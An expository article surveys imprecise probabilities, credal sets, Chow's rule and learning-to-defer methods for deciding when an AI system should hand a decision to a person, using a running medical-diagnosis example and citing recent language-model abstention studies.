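# Imprecise probabilities as a basis for AI systems deciding when to defer

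## Deferral and sets of probabilities: the basic ideas

An AI system that makes or suggests decisions can leave some of them to a person, but it needs a rule for choosing which. The usual rule compares a single number, the system's confidence in its answer, with a threshold. Imprecise probability is an older branch of statistics and philosophy that represents uncertainty by a set of probabilities, often an interval such as 65% to 95%. The less evidence there is, the wider the interval.

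Suppose a system that proposes diagnoses from patients' records has 80% confidence in its diagnosis for each of two patients. The first figure is based on 5,000 similar earlier cases, in which the diagnosis was right 4,000 times. The second is based on five cases, in which it was right four times. A rule that uses only confidence must treat the two patients alike, yet one more wrong diagnosis would leave the first figure at about 80% and lower the second to 67%. Many people would want a doctor to see the second patient first. It is less clear whether that preference is justified, and whether acting on it requires a set of probabilities.

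### Deferring, abstaining and what they pay

A system defers when it hands a decision to a person or another system, and abstains when it gives no answer. Abstention has a fixed cost or none, while the cost of deferral depends on who receives the case. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) suggests a deferral cost with two parts: α, which applies only if the expert gets the case wrong, and β, which applies whenever the expert is consulted. A system should therefore defer less often to a careless radiologist than to a good one.

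Throughout, the diagnostic system receives a payoff of 1 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one, and 0 for deferring. If p is the probability that its answer is right, answering has an expected payoff of p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, which is positive when p exceeds 0.75. At 80% the expected payoff is 0.2, so a system that relies on scalar confidence, a single number for how likely its answer is to be right, will answer for both patients.

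Researchers already score language models in this way. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed telling a model that a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence it needs before answering. Setting t to 0.75 makes the penalty 3 (the preprint gives 2, evidently a slip). Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, applied an equivalent rule at that threshold to four small open language models, each at three stages of training. All twelve versions scored worse than they would have by never answering. Another evaluation, *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), deducts 4 points for a mistake, which raises the break-even confidence to 80%, the same figure as for the two patients.

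Setting the value of deferral at zero is convenient but not always realistic. Suppose a doctor is right about such patients 90% of the time and the doctor's mistakes carry the same penalty as the system's. The doctor's decision is then worth 4 × 0.9 − 3 = 0.6, so deferring is worth 0 only if the consultation itself subtracts 0.6. If the consultation subtracted nothing, the system would need more than 90% confidence to justify answering.

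### Chance and ignorance

The two patients differ in where the uncertainty comes from. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person might give each answer 50% in both cases, but a dictionary settles only the second. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the case itself, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data could reduce.

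For the first patient, nearly all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. The system has a good estimate of how often the diagnosis is right for records like this one, and another thousand such records would not help it identify the patients for whom the diagnosis is wrong. For the second patient, the system is unsure of the rate itself. The rate could easily be 60%, in which case answering would lose 0.6 on average.

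Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to an agent that has to decide at once, a point Bayesians often press. The source matters when the agent can refuse or wait. A doctor who sees only the same record as the system can hardly improve on its prediction if the uncertainty is due to chance (aleatoric), but may well do so if it is due to the system's ignorance (epistemic) and she has met the disease before. The line between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the information available. Two groups of patients that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly when another is added, which shows that what looked like chance was partly ignorance. A doctor who can order a blood test may therefore be able to reduce uncertainty that the system cannot, and a rule that defers only on epistemic uncertainty could fail to pass on cases in which she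 would have helped.

### Balanced evidence and no evidence

The philosophical argument for sets of probabilities starts from a distinction that the economist John Maynard Keynes drew in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) between the probability of a conclusion and the weight of the argument, which is the amount of evidence on which the conclusion rests. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always increases the weight. The philosopher James Joyce later distinguished weight from the balance of the evidence, meaning the direction in which the evidence points.

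A single probability cannot show both how evenly the evidence is balanced and how much evidence there is. *Imprecise Probabilities* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2014) gives a version of the standard example, which uses two coins. Someone has watched a hundred tosses of a coin known to be fair, and about half came up heads. Nobody has tossed the other coin or knows anything about its bias. By symmetry, the natural probability of heads is 0.5 for both coins, even though there is a good deal of evenly balanced evidence about the first and none about the second.

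Isaac Levi, who defended sets of probabilities from the 1970s on, drew a stronger conclusion. He argued that refusing to name a number can come from a clear judgement that any number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on the available evidence, rather than from a failure of introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* quotes him on this. The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book gave the field its name, similarly argued that where there is almost no information, no reasoning, however clever, will single out one reasonable action. This matters in practice for an AI system that can defer, because a single probability always ranks answering above, below or level with deferring, even when the evidence leaves the comparison open.

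The alternative is a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions that one treats as compatible with the evidence. The set is usually closed and convex, where convex means that it contains every mixture of its members. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The upper probability that a diagnosis is right equals 1 minus the lower probability that it is wrong. The interval width is the upper probability minus the lower. Joyce assigns the fair coin the set {0.5}, which has width 0, and the unknown coin the whole interval from 0 to 1.

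Records of earlier cases usually fall somewhere between these extremes. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) build their sets from the training cases near the new one, keeping every distribution that explains those cases nearly as well as the best-fitting one. Suppose "nearly as well" means the distribution makes the observed record at least 15% as likely as the best fit does. The first patient's interval then runs from 79% to 81%, and the second patient's from 37% to 99%. Both intervals include 80%, but only the second contains probabilities at which answering would lose.

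The width of a probability interval doesn't reliably measure how little evidence there is, because conflicting evidence can also make the interval wide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes this problem with using width as a measure, which Walley tentatively suggested. If two equally reliable witnesses describe a coin, one as biased towards heads and the other as biased towards tails, the interval is wide although there is plenty of testimony. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin compared two tennis matches. In one, you have been told nothing about the players. In the other, you know that one player is far better, but not which. The range of probabilities for a win by the first server is wide in both, though in the second match one more fact would nearly settle who will win. Gärdenfors and Sahlin therefore attached a degree of reliability to each probability in the set. A plain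 interval doesn't include that information, so a system that defers on width alone cannot tell a doctor whether the records were few or contradictory.

A Bayesian can answer this whole argument with a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over probabilities, which also distinguishes the two coins. It is concentrated at 0.5 for the fair coin and spread from 0 to 1 for the unknown one. But a single choice by expected payoff depends only on the distribution's average, which is 0.5 for both coins.

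### Ellsberg's urn

Should the difference ever change a choice, then? The decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people let it do so. His best-known example is an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and you choose between bets that all pay the same prize:

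| Bet | Wins on | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | blue | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer I to II and also IV to III. No single assignment of probabilities to the three colours fits both preferences. Choosing I over II implies that red is more likely than blue. Choosing IV over III implies that blue or yellow is more likely than red or yellow. Yellow appears in both, so blue must be more likely than red. Intervals of probability remove the contradiction. In each pair, people choose the bet whose chances they know, which also has the better worst case (1/3 against 0 in the first pair and 2/3 against 1/3 in the second). Ellsberg stressed that such behaviour is "deliberate and orderly" and follows a simple rule, even though no probabilities would make it maximise expected utility.

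How much this proves is disputed. The pattern is robust in many experiments, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites studies in which it is rarer than textbooks suggest. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain it as a habit from ordinary life, where a stranger who offers a bet has often rigged the odds. If they are right, people are guarding against being cheated, and a system facing an honest but unfamiliar patient has no reason to copy them. The urn example shows that avoiding unknown odds can be a consistent policy, but not that it leads to better outcomes. The argument from weight of evidence is about what a representation should record, so it would hold even if Ellsberg's subjects were mistaken.

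### Three summaries of one ensemble

Neural networks do not normally provide a count of similar cases. A common substitute is an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks that have, for instance, different random starting points. Suppose the diagnostic system has three networks, and their estimates of the probability that the proposed diagnosis is right for the second patient are 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95.

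The average is 0.80, and a system that passes on only the average is again using scalar confidence. The variance, which is the mean squared distance from the average, is (0.0225 + 0 + 0.0225)/3 = 0.015. It is one form of ensemble disagreement, a scalar measure of how far the models' predictions differ. Another common form is mutual information, which compares the entropy of the average prediction with the average entropy of the separate predictions. The smallest and largest predictions give the interval from 0.65 to 0.95. Mixing the three models cannot produce a probability outside this interval because, as *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) points out, the lower and upper probabilities of a set built from finitely many models always occur at one of those models.

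If the networks had given 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81 for the first patient, the average would again be 0.80, but the variance would be only about 0.00007 and the interval only 0.02 wide. Variance therefore distinguishes the two patients, as the interval does, and a threshold on it would send the right one to the doctor. The advantage of the interval is that it can be converted directly into payoffs. The expected payoff of answering ranges from −0.40 to +0.80 across the second patient's interval and from +0.16 to +0.24 across the first patient's. A cautious rule that uses the lowest value would defer the second patient and answer for the first. A variance of 0.015 can't be converted into payoffs this way, so someone has to tune a threshold for it.

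The interval loses information too. If 98 of a hundred networks give 0.80, one gives 0.65 and one gives 0.95, the variance falls to 0.00045, but the interval is the same as before, with each end set by a single outlier. A second-order distribution would give each outlier a weight of one hundredth. A credal set gives its members no weights, which is appropriate if there are no grounds for weighting them but loses information if there are.

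*Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* (Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale, 2026), from lectures at a summer school on imprecise probabilities, separates three choices that are easy to confuse: how to obtain the collection of models, how to turn their predictions into a set, and how to decide with the set. The second patient shows why the first choice matters. Five earlier cases supported an interval from 37% to 99%, while the three networks produced one from 65% to 95%. Networks that learned from the same five cases in much the same way can agree more closely than the evidence warrants, and drawing an interval around their predictions does not correct that.

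### Two ways to measure the result

Coverage is the share of cases the system decides rather than defers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases. A system can nearly always raise its accuracy by deciding only the easiest cases, so either figure means little without the other. The accuracy-rejection curve shows both. To draw it, an evaluator ranks test cases by uncertainty, removes the most uncertain ones step by step, and plots accuracy on the remaining cases.

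Suppose five diagnoses, ordered from most to least certain, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The last column uses the running payoffs, with 0 for every case the system hands over.

| Cases decided | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 60% | −3 |
| 4 | 80% | 75% | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 67% | −1 |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | 2 |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 1 |

The curve dips at 60% coverage because the system defers on a correct diagnosis while keeping a wrong one it was more certain about. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which here is roughly the average of the five accuracies, 0.80. A perfect ranking of the same five diagnoses would reach 0.87, and a random one would average 0.60. The operator can't tell from this area alone how many cases the system should decide. Under these payoffs the best policy is to decide two cases, and deciding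 all five is much worse than deciding none.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. The formula in *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) counts ties as half. The example has two wrong and three right diagnoses, which form six pairs of one wrong and one right diagnosis. The last diagnosis is more uncertain than all three right ones, and the other wrong one is more uncertain than two of them. The wrong diagnosis is therefore more uncertain in five of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. A value of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to a perfect ranking. Halving every uncertainty score would leave both AUROC and the accuracy-rejection curve unchanged, but a system with a fixed threshold would defer far fewer cases.

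Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) use AUROC for a different test in *probly*, a software package for comparing uncertainty methods. Their test measures how well a score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A method can do well on it and still be poor at finding the network's mistakes, because a network gets many familiar cases wrong and some unfamiliar ones right.

Both measurements need one score per case, so testing an interval method with them requires reducing each interval to a single number, and the result depends on which number is used. For example, suppose one case has an interval from 0.50 to 0.52 and another has an interval from 0.78 to 0.98. Ranking by width sends the second case to the doctor first, while ranking by lower probability sends the first. The ranking by lower probability is better under the payoffs in the running example, because answering the first case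 loses at every probability in its interval and answering the second gains at every probability in its interval.

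## How far a single probability goes

A single probability is enough for many decisions about when to defer. If it accurately gives the probability that the system's answer is right, and the payoffs are fixed, deferring when it falls below a threshold does at least as well as any other use of the same information.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow derived the threshold in papers of 1957 and 1970, while working on machines that read printed characters. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −k, and no answer scores 0. If p is the probability of being right, answering has an expected score of p − k(1 − p), which equals (1 + k)p − k. This is at least zero when p ≥ k/(1 + k). The system therefore needs 75% confidence to answer when the penalty k is 3, as in the running example, 50% when it is 1, and 90% when it is 9. If there is no penalty, the threshold is zero and the system should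 always guess.

The threshold moves when handing over a case has a value of its own. If deferring is worth v, the system should answer when p ≥ (k + v)/(1 + k). In the earlier example, where the doctor's decision was worth 0.6, this gives 90%. Refusing can also have a downside, because someone still has to deal with the question. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models, deducts a fixed amount C for each needless refusal, so its threshold is (k − C)/(1 + k). With k = 3 and the test's standard setting of C = 2, a model should answer when p is above 25%.

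The total payoff is the sum of the payoffs on separate cases, so taking the better option in every case also gives the highest expected total. If the doctor has time for only 20 of 100 patients and is equally good with all of them, the system should pass her the 20 with the lowest p, since swapping one of them for a patient with a higher p would lower the expected number of right answers. An interval or a variance can't improve on this as long as p is correct. For that, p must at least be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers to which the system gives 80% are right.

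### Comparing the system with the person

Doctors are usually better with some patients than others, and learning to defer is the branch of machine learning that takes such differences into account. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) state its basic rule, which they also credit to Chow. The system should defer when its expected loss on a case exceeds the expert's by at least the penalty for asking.

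In the running example, a wrong diagnosis is worth 4 less than a right one. If p is the system's confidence, q is the probability that the doctor is right about this patient, and c is the value lost by asking her, the system should defer when 4(q − p) ≥ c, which means p ≤ q − c/4. With q = 0.9 and c = 0.6, the threshold is again 75%. Suppose the system has 70% confidence for each of two patients, and the doctor would be right 95% of the time about one, who has a disease in her specialty, and 65% of the time about the other. The thresholds are then 80% and 50%, so the system should defer only on the first patient. A rule that used only the system's confidence would treat the two patients alike. Distinguishing them requires q as well as p, but both can be single probabilities rather than intervals.

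To estimate q, the system needs a record of the doctor's earlier decisions on cases with known outcomes. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) describe two ways of training with such a record. In single-stage training, one network learns to diagnose and to defer together. It has an extra label for each expert, so a network choosing among three diseases gets "doctor" as a fourth option. If it picks a disease, its loss is 1 if the diagnosis is wrong and 0 if it is right. If it picks "doctor", its loss is the penalty set for deferring, for instance 1 if the doctor was wrong about that patient and 0 if she was right.

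This loss jumps between values, so training cannot reduce it by small adjustments to the network. Researchers replace it with a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. The network spreads a total weight of 1 over its four options. In one of the simplest surrogates that Mao and colleagues analyse, if the doctor was wrong, the loss is 1 minus the weight on the true disease. If she was right, the weight on "doctor" is subtracted as well. If the network puts 0.3 on the true disease and 0.5 on "doctor", for example, its loss is 0.7 if the doctor was wrong and 0.2 if she was right. Over many patients, training therefore moves weight to "doctor" for the kinds of case she handles better than the network.

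Two-stage training keeps the diagnostic model fixed and trains only the part that decides who gets each case, which suits large models that are expensive to retrain. In both approaches, a surrogate is Bayes-consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the real loss, given a network flexible enough to represent any function. A separate guarantee applies to a limited class of networks. It holds if minimizing the surrogate finds a network that makes no errors whenever the class contains one. Several surrogates from 2020 to 2022 lacked this second guarantee, and Mao and colleagues proved it for new ones that cover several experts. Both guarantees concern new cases from the same distribution as the training data.

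### Why the spread drops out

For one decision with fixed payoffs, a second-order distribution matters only through its mean, and the proof is short. Suppose the rate at which the diagnosis is right for such patients might be θ₁, θ₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1. If the rate is θᵢ, answering is worth 4θᵢ − 3. The expected payoff is therefore

Σ wᵢ(4θᵢ − 3) = 4 Σ wᵢθᵢ − 3 = 4m − 3,

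where m is the mean rate. Nothing else about the weights is left in the result. The same holds with more options and outcomes, because the expected payoff of each option is a sum of fixed payoffs multiplied by probabilities, and averaging such a sum gives the same result as averaging the probabilities first.

Suppose the three networks in the earlier example give one patient rates of 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, all equally likely. Answering is then worth −0.4, 0.2 or 0.8, which averages 0.2. If the rates for another patient are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, the average is also 0.2. A Bayesian who accepts these weights therefore gains nothing from knowing which patient has the wider spread.

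A Bayesian can still treat the two patients differently, because the mean also depends on the prior, the distribution held before seeing the records. Someone who starts by regarding every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely gets a mean of 4,001/5,002, or 80%, for the patient with 5,000 similar cases and 5/7, or 71%, for the patient with five. That person answers for the first patient and defers on the second, as many people wanted, using a single number for each.

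The weakness is that the second patient's result depends heavily on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice for a state of ignorance, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. With it, the mean is 4.5/6, or exactly 75%, so answering and deferring are equally good. A prior worth ten earlier cases, eight of them right, gives 80%, so the system should answer. For the first patient, all three priors give 80%. Defenders of credal sets think a system should not hide this dependence on the prior. A Bayesian can reply that the system must either answer or defer for the second patient, and that choosing a prior is a reasonable way to decide.

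### Where the argument stops

The proof covers a single decision, but deferring often provides information for later ones. Suppose the system finds out whether its diagnosis was right only when a doctor examines the patient, and more patients of the same kind will follow. Its rate of correct diagnoses is equally likely to be 0.65, 0.80 or 0.95. Answering now is worth 0.2. If the system defers, there is a 20% chance that the doctor finds its diagnosis wrong. The mean rate then drops to 0.725, at which answering would lose 0.1 per patient, and the system can avoid that loss by deferring from then on. Deferring once therefore gains an average of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for each later patient. If there are more than ten later patients, this outweighs the 0.2 lost by not answering now. With rates of 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, one mistake would leave the mean at almost exactly 0.80 and change no later decision,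 so the information would be worth nothing.

A second-order distribution is enough to work out how much the spread matters here, so a credal set isn't necessary. Some rules for choosing with credal sets also lead an agent to turn down free information.

Giving each step a separate probability can also mislead when a task takes many steps. If an agent has a known, independent 80% chance of being right at each of ten steps, it has an 11% chance of getting all ten right. If its rate is the same at every step but equally likely to be 65%, 80% or 95%, that chance rises to 24%, although its chance at each step still averages 80%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that calibrated confidence at each step does not guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole task. In its experiments with four language models on tasks of up to 50 steps,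 the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

Aversion to risk is compatible with the proof if it concerns each patient separately. A hospital that is especially averse to mistakes can score each one as −5 instead of −3, which raises the threshold to 83%. Aversion to a bad total is different, because uncertainty about the rate makes the total more variable. Over 100 patients, the expected total is 20 whether the rate is known to be 80% or is equally likely to be 65%, 80% or 95%. But the standard deviation of the total is 16 with the known rate and about 51 with the unknown one, which has a one-in-three chance of being 65% and producing an expected loss of 40.

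Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of not knowing the rate itself, can change even a single decision. The people who preferred Ellsberg's known odds showed it. Suppose a hospital works out the expected payoff at each possible rate, triples any that are negative, and averages the results. For the second patient it gets (−1.2 + 0.2 + 0.8)/3, or about −0.07, so it prefers to defer. For the first patient every expected payoff is positive, so it lets the system answer. The maximin rule, which considers only the lowest expected payoff, is the extreme case of this attitude. A Bayesian will object that, by its own estimates, the hospital is giving up an average of 0.2 by deferring on the second patient. Whether that is a mistake or a legitimate preference is a philosophical question that the proof can't settle, because it assumes the hospital maximizes expected payoff.

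The proof also takes the second-order distribution as given, but the model behind it may be wrong. Suppose the diagnosis is right for 95% of patients under 70, who make up two-thirds of the total, and for 50% of the rest, but the system assumes one rate for all ages. After 5,000 records it will be almost certain that the rate is 80%. That figure is calibrated for the group as a whole, but for an older patient, answering loses 1 on average. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis (Rabanser, 2025), explains why calibration alone cannot repair a score that ranks cases badly, and here every patient gets the same score. An interval from 79% to 81% would be no better. The system would need a set that included models with different rates for different ages.

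Finally, conditions can change after the system has learned its probabilities. Moon gives an example from the small open language models whose scores were all below zero. He used TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, to correct their estimates of whether their own answers were right, then applied the 75% threshold to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. The models answered 29% of the questions and did worse than if they had answered none. When the correction was fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the models were too cautious instead. A second-order distribution fitted to the wrong questions would probably have failed too. A wide enough set of probabilities might have prevented the losses, but the models would also have withheld more right answers.

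### Do language models follow a threshold?

Scalar rules can be tested on language models, because a user can state the payoffs in the prompt and check whether the model's decisions fit them. Some models act roughly as if they had a threshold even when the prompt doesn't give one. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions twice, first without and then with an option to abstain. They compared its confidence in the first run, calibrated on other questions, with its abstentions in the second. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and it was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%.

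However, the transition was gradual. On the fitted curve, GPT-4o still abstains about a quarter of the time at 97% confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 64% to 69%. With the running payoffs, its choices would average −0.10 per question, better than −0.45 for answering everything but worse than 0 for answering nothing.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether confidence causes the decision. They changed the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B along a direction that separates its high-confidence answers from its low-confidence ones. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed hardest towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when pushed hardest towards high confidence.

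Following a threshold that someone else sets is harder. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions, with the reward for abstaining stated in each prompt. The models abstained more as the threshold rose from 0 to 90%, but all four scored worse at thresholds of 75% and 90% than they would have by always abstaining.

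Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers measure progress. Most benchmarks count only right answers, which sets k to zero, so guessing is always the best policy. To illustrate the effect, they had each model answer a question twice and abstain if the answers conflicted. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the procedure. When the prompt stated a rule equivalent to deducting 1 point per mistake, the same procedure raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

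In another test, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a mistake would lose them anywhere from 0.1 to 100 points. The size of the penalty hardly changed how often the models abstained on three sets of questions, ranging from school mathematics to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. The models' reported confidence hardly changed either, which is appropriate because the penalty has no bearing on whether an answer is right. Instructing the models to use that confidence when deciding whether to abstain made little difference.

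The researchers then ignored the models' own decisions and applied Chow's threshold to their reported confidence. On the hardest questions, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models. GPT-5-mini, for example, went from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten still scored below zero, mainly because they were badly overconfident. GPT-4.1-mini reported 91% confidence on average, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 percentage points. The models therefore have two separate faults, in that they do not apply the threshold and their probabilities are wrong. Replacing the single probability with an interval would not fix the first fault, and would help with the second only if the interval extended down to the true accuracy.

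Prompts that do more than state the payoffs can help. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked for a confidence score, listed principles such as truthfulness and humility, and announced 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Under these payoffs, a model should answer when it is at least 70% confident. After each abstention, they asked for a best guess to see whether the model had withheld a right or wrong answer. On PopQA with no special instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those wrong. With the new prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of those wrong. It withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones.

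That is an improvement, but it scores only about 0.34 points per question under the announced payoffs, less than the 0.4 from always abstaining. A threshold on GPT-5 mini's stated confidence that let through the same number of answers did slightly better, with 32% wrong. But averaged over three models, the prompt separated right answers from wrong ones better than the best thresholding method did.

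### Abstention that depends on wording

A model may abstain more often without following the threshold. Moon kept the threshold at 75% and changed only the prompt's wording. The rates are averages over the same twelve versions of small open models.

| Prompt | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Threshold rule plus a request for a short reply | 9% |
| Threshold rule, paraphrase B | 10% |
| Threshold rule, standard wording | 20% |
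| Threshold rule as point penalties | 24% |
| Threshold rule, paraphrase A | 35% |
| Permission to abstain, no threshold | 55% |
| Threshold rule plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

With the last of these prompts, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points. The rate had little room to rise there, but with the standard wording it had plenty of room and fell by 5.5 points. Moon also told the models the probability that their own answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

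Merely offering another option can have a similar effect. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added "Unknown" as an option on logic questions that three models had to label true or false. Every question had a definite answer, but the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. They chose an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" nearly as often when it replaced "Unknown", and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the extra option made little difference.

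When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, the models got about 66% right, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that the models can answer these questions. Chow's rule supports a more limited conclusion. If there were no penalty for mistakes, the models should have answered. But if a correct answer earned 1 point and a mistake lost 3, answering at 66% would lose an average of 0.36 points per question, and abstaining would be correct. A clearer sign of a fault is that the models abstained because of an extra word, although the stakes had not changed.

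### Ability, reasoning and training

More capable models do not reliably make better decisions about when to answer. Lei and colleagues tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, half of which were unanswerable because they lacked information or contained false premises. Language models judged how serious a mistake on each question would be, and their ranking correlated at 0.71 with human annotators' ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for GPT-5, but it refused only 62% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 80% for GPT-5. On a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower overall, at 0.730 against 0.735. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest score, 0.823, although it answered only 62% of the answerable questions correctly.

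Letting four of the models reason before replying raised their accuracy on answerable questions by 7 to 18 points at the highest settings, but lowered their refusal rate on unanswerable ones by 9 to 24 points. Overall scores changed by between −0.06 and +0.03. Half the questions were unanswerable, a higher share than most users ask, and this favours cautious models. The ranking of the models also changes considerably when the penalty for a needless refusal is 8 points or more instead of 2. In a smaller test, every model scored better when its replies were ranked by self-reported confidence as well as by whether it had answered, so the models' reported confidence contained useful information that their decisions to answer or refuse did not reflect.

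Developers can also train a model on the payoffs directly. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a fixed penalty for a mistake. Models trained with different penalties differed in how cautious they were, and separate models for each penalty did better than a single model that had to adjust to the penalty it was given.

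Moon ran into the same difficulty when he trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, a looser threshold it had not seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds correctly answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when also told to keep the reply to a few words, both versions answered more than 90% of the questions at the 75% threshold.

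## How probability intervals are built

When a rule defers because the lower probability is too low, the method used to build the interval can change the decision. From the same ten patient records, one common method gives a lower probability of 67% and another gives 50%. Researchers build intervals in five main ways. The simplest needs only a count of similar cases, and the other four also work for neural networks, which don't provide such a count.

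### Counting similar cases

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model of 1996 starts from a count of observations. Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, introduces it with Walley's example of a closed bag of coloured marbles. Six draws produce blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and the task is to find the probability that the next marble is red. A Bayesian with a uniform prior gets 2/8 if the categories are red and not red, 2/9 if they are red, blue and green, and 2/10 if there is a fourth category for other colours. The answer depends on an arbitrary choice about how to group the colours other than red.

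Walley's model uses many priors at once. Each prior works like s imaginary earlier draws, of which a fraction t were red. After n red marbles in N real draws, that prior gives the next marble a probability of (n + st)/(N + s) of being red. Walley fixes s and lets t take every value between 0 and 1, so the interval runs from n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s). The interval doesn't depend on how the other colours are grouped. With s = 2, one red marble in six draws gives an interval of 1/8 to 3/8. Before the first draw, the interval is 0 to 1.

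If the diagnostic system was right in 8 of 10 similar cases, the same formula gives an interval of 8/12 to 10/12, or 0.67 to 0.83. If it was right in 80 of 100, the interval is 80/102 to 82/102, or 0.78 to 0.80. A system that answers only when the lower end is at least 0.75 therefore defers in the first case and answers in the second, although the success rate is 80% in both.

The value of s determines how soon the system starts to answer. At a success rate of 80%, the lower end reaches 0.75 after 15 × s cases, so it takes 30 cases if s is 2 and 15 if s is 1. Walley suggested a value between 1 and 2, according to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009). One way to choose s is to require that the first observation halve the interval's width, which gives s = 1 here. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test* (2014) applies this requirement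 to a related model for comparing two samples and gets an s of about 0.41, but acknowledges that the choice is subjective.

A small s can be a poor choice for rare events. If engineers believe that a certain failure has a probability of at least 1%, then with s = 2, 98 observations without a failure reduce the lower probability from 1% to 0.02%. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) rejects s = 2 for this reason and lets s vary between two limits. The interval then also widens when the data contradict prior expectations. If doctors expect a success rate of 90% to 95%, and s ranges from 2 to 10, 9 correct diagnoses out of 10 give an interval from 0.90 to 0.925, while 8 out of 10 give a wider one, from 0.82 to 0.875.

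The interval also leaves out ordinary sampling error. If the true success rate is 80%, the number of right diagnoses in 100 cases typically varies by about 4 in either direction, yet the interval with s = 2 is only about 2 percentage points wide. It contains the true rate only if the count is 80 or 81, which happens about 20% of the time. The interval is meant to show how far the priors disagree about the next case, so an operator who reads its lower end as a safe estimate of the long-run rate will trust the system too much.

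### The range of an ensemble

The range from the smallest to the largest prediction in an ensemble also works with several possible diagnoses, each of which gets its own interval. Suppose three networks consider three diseases:

| | Disease A | Disease B | Disease C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Network 2 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
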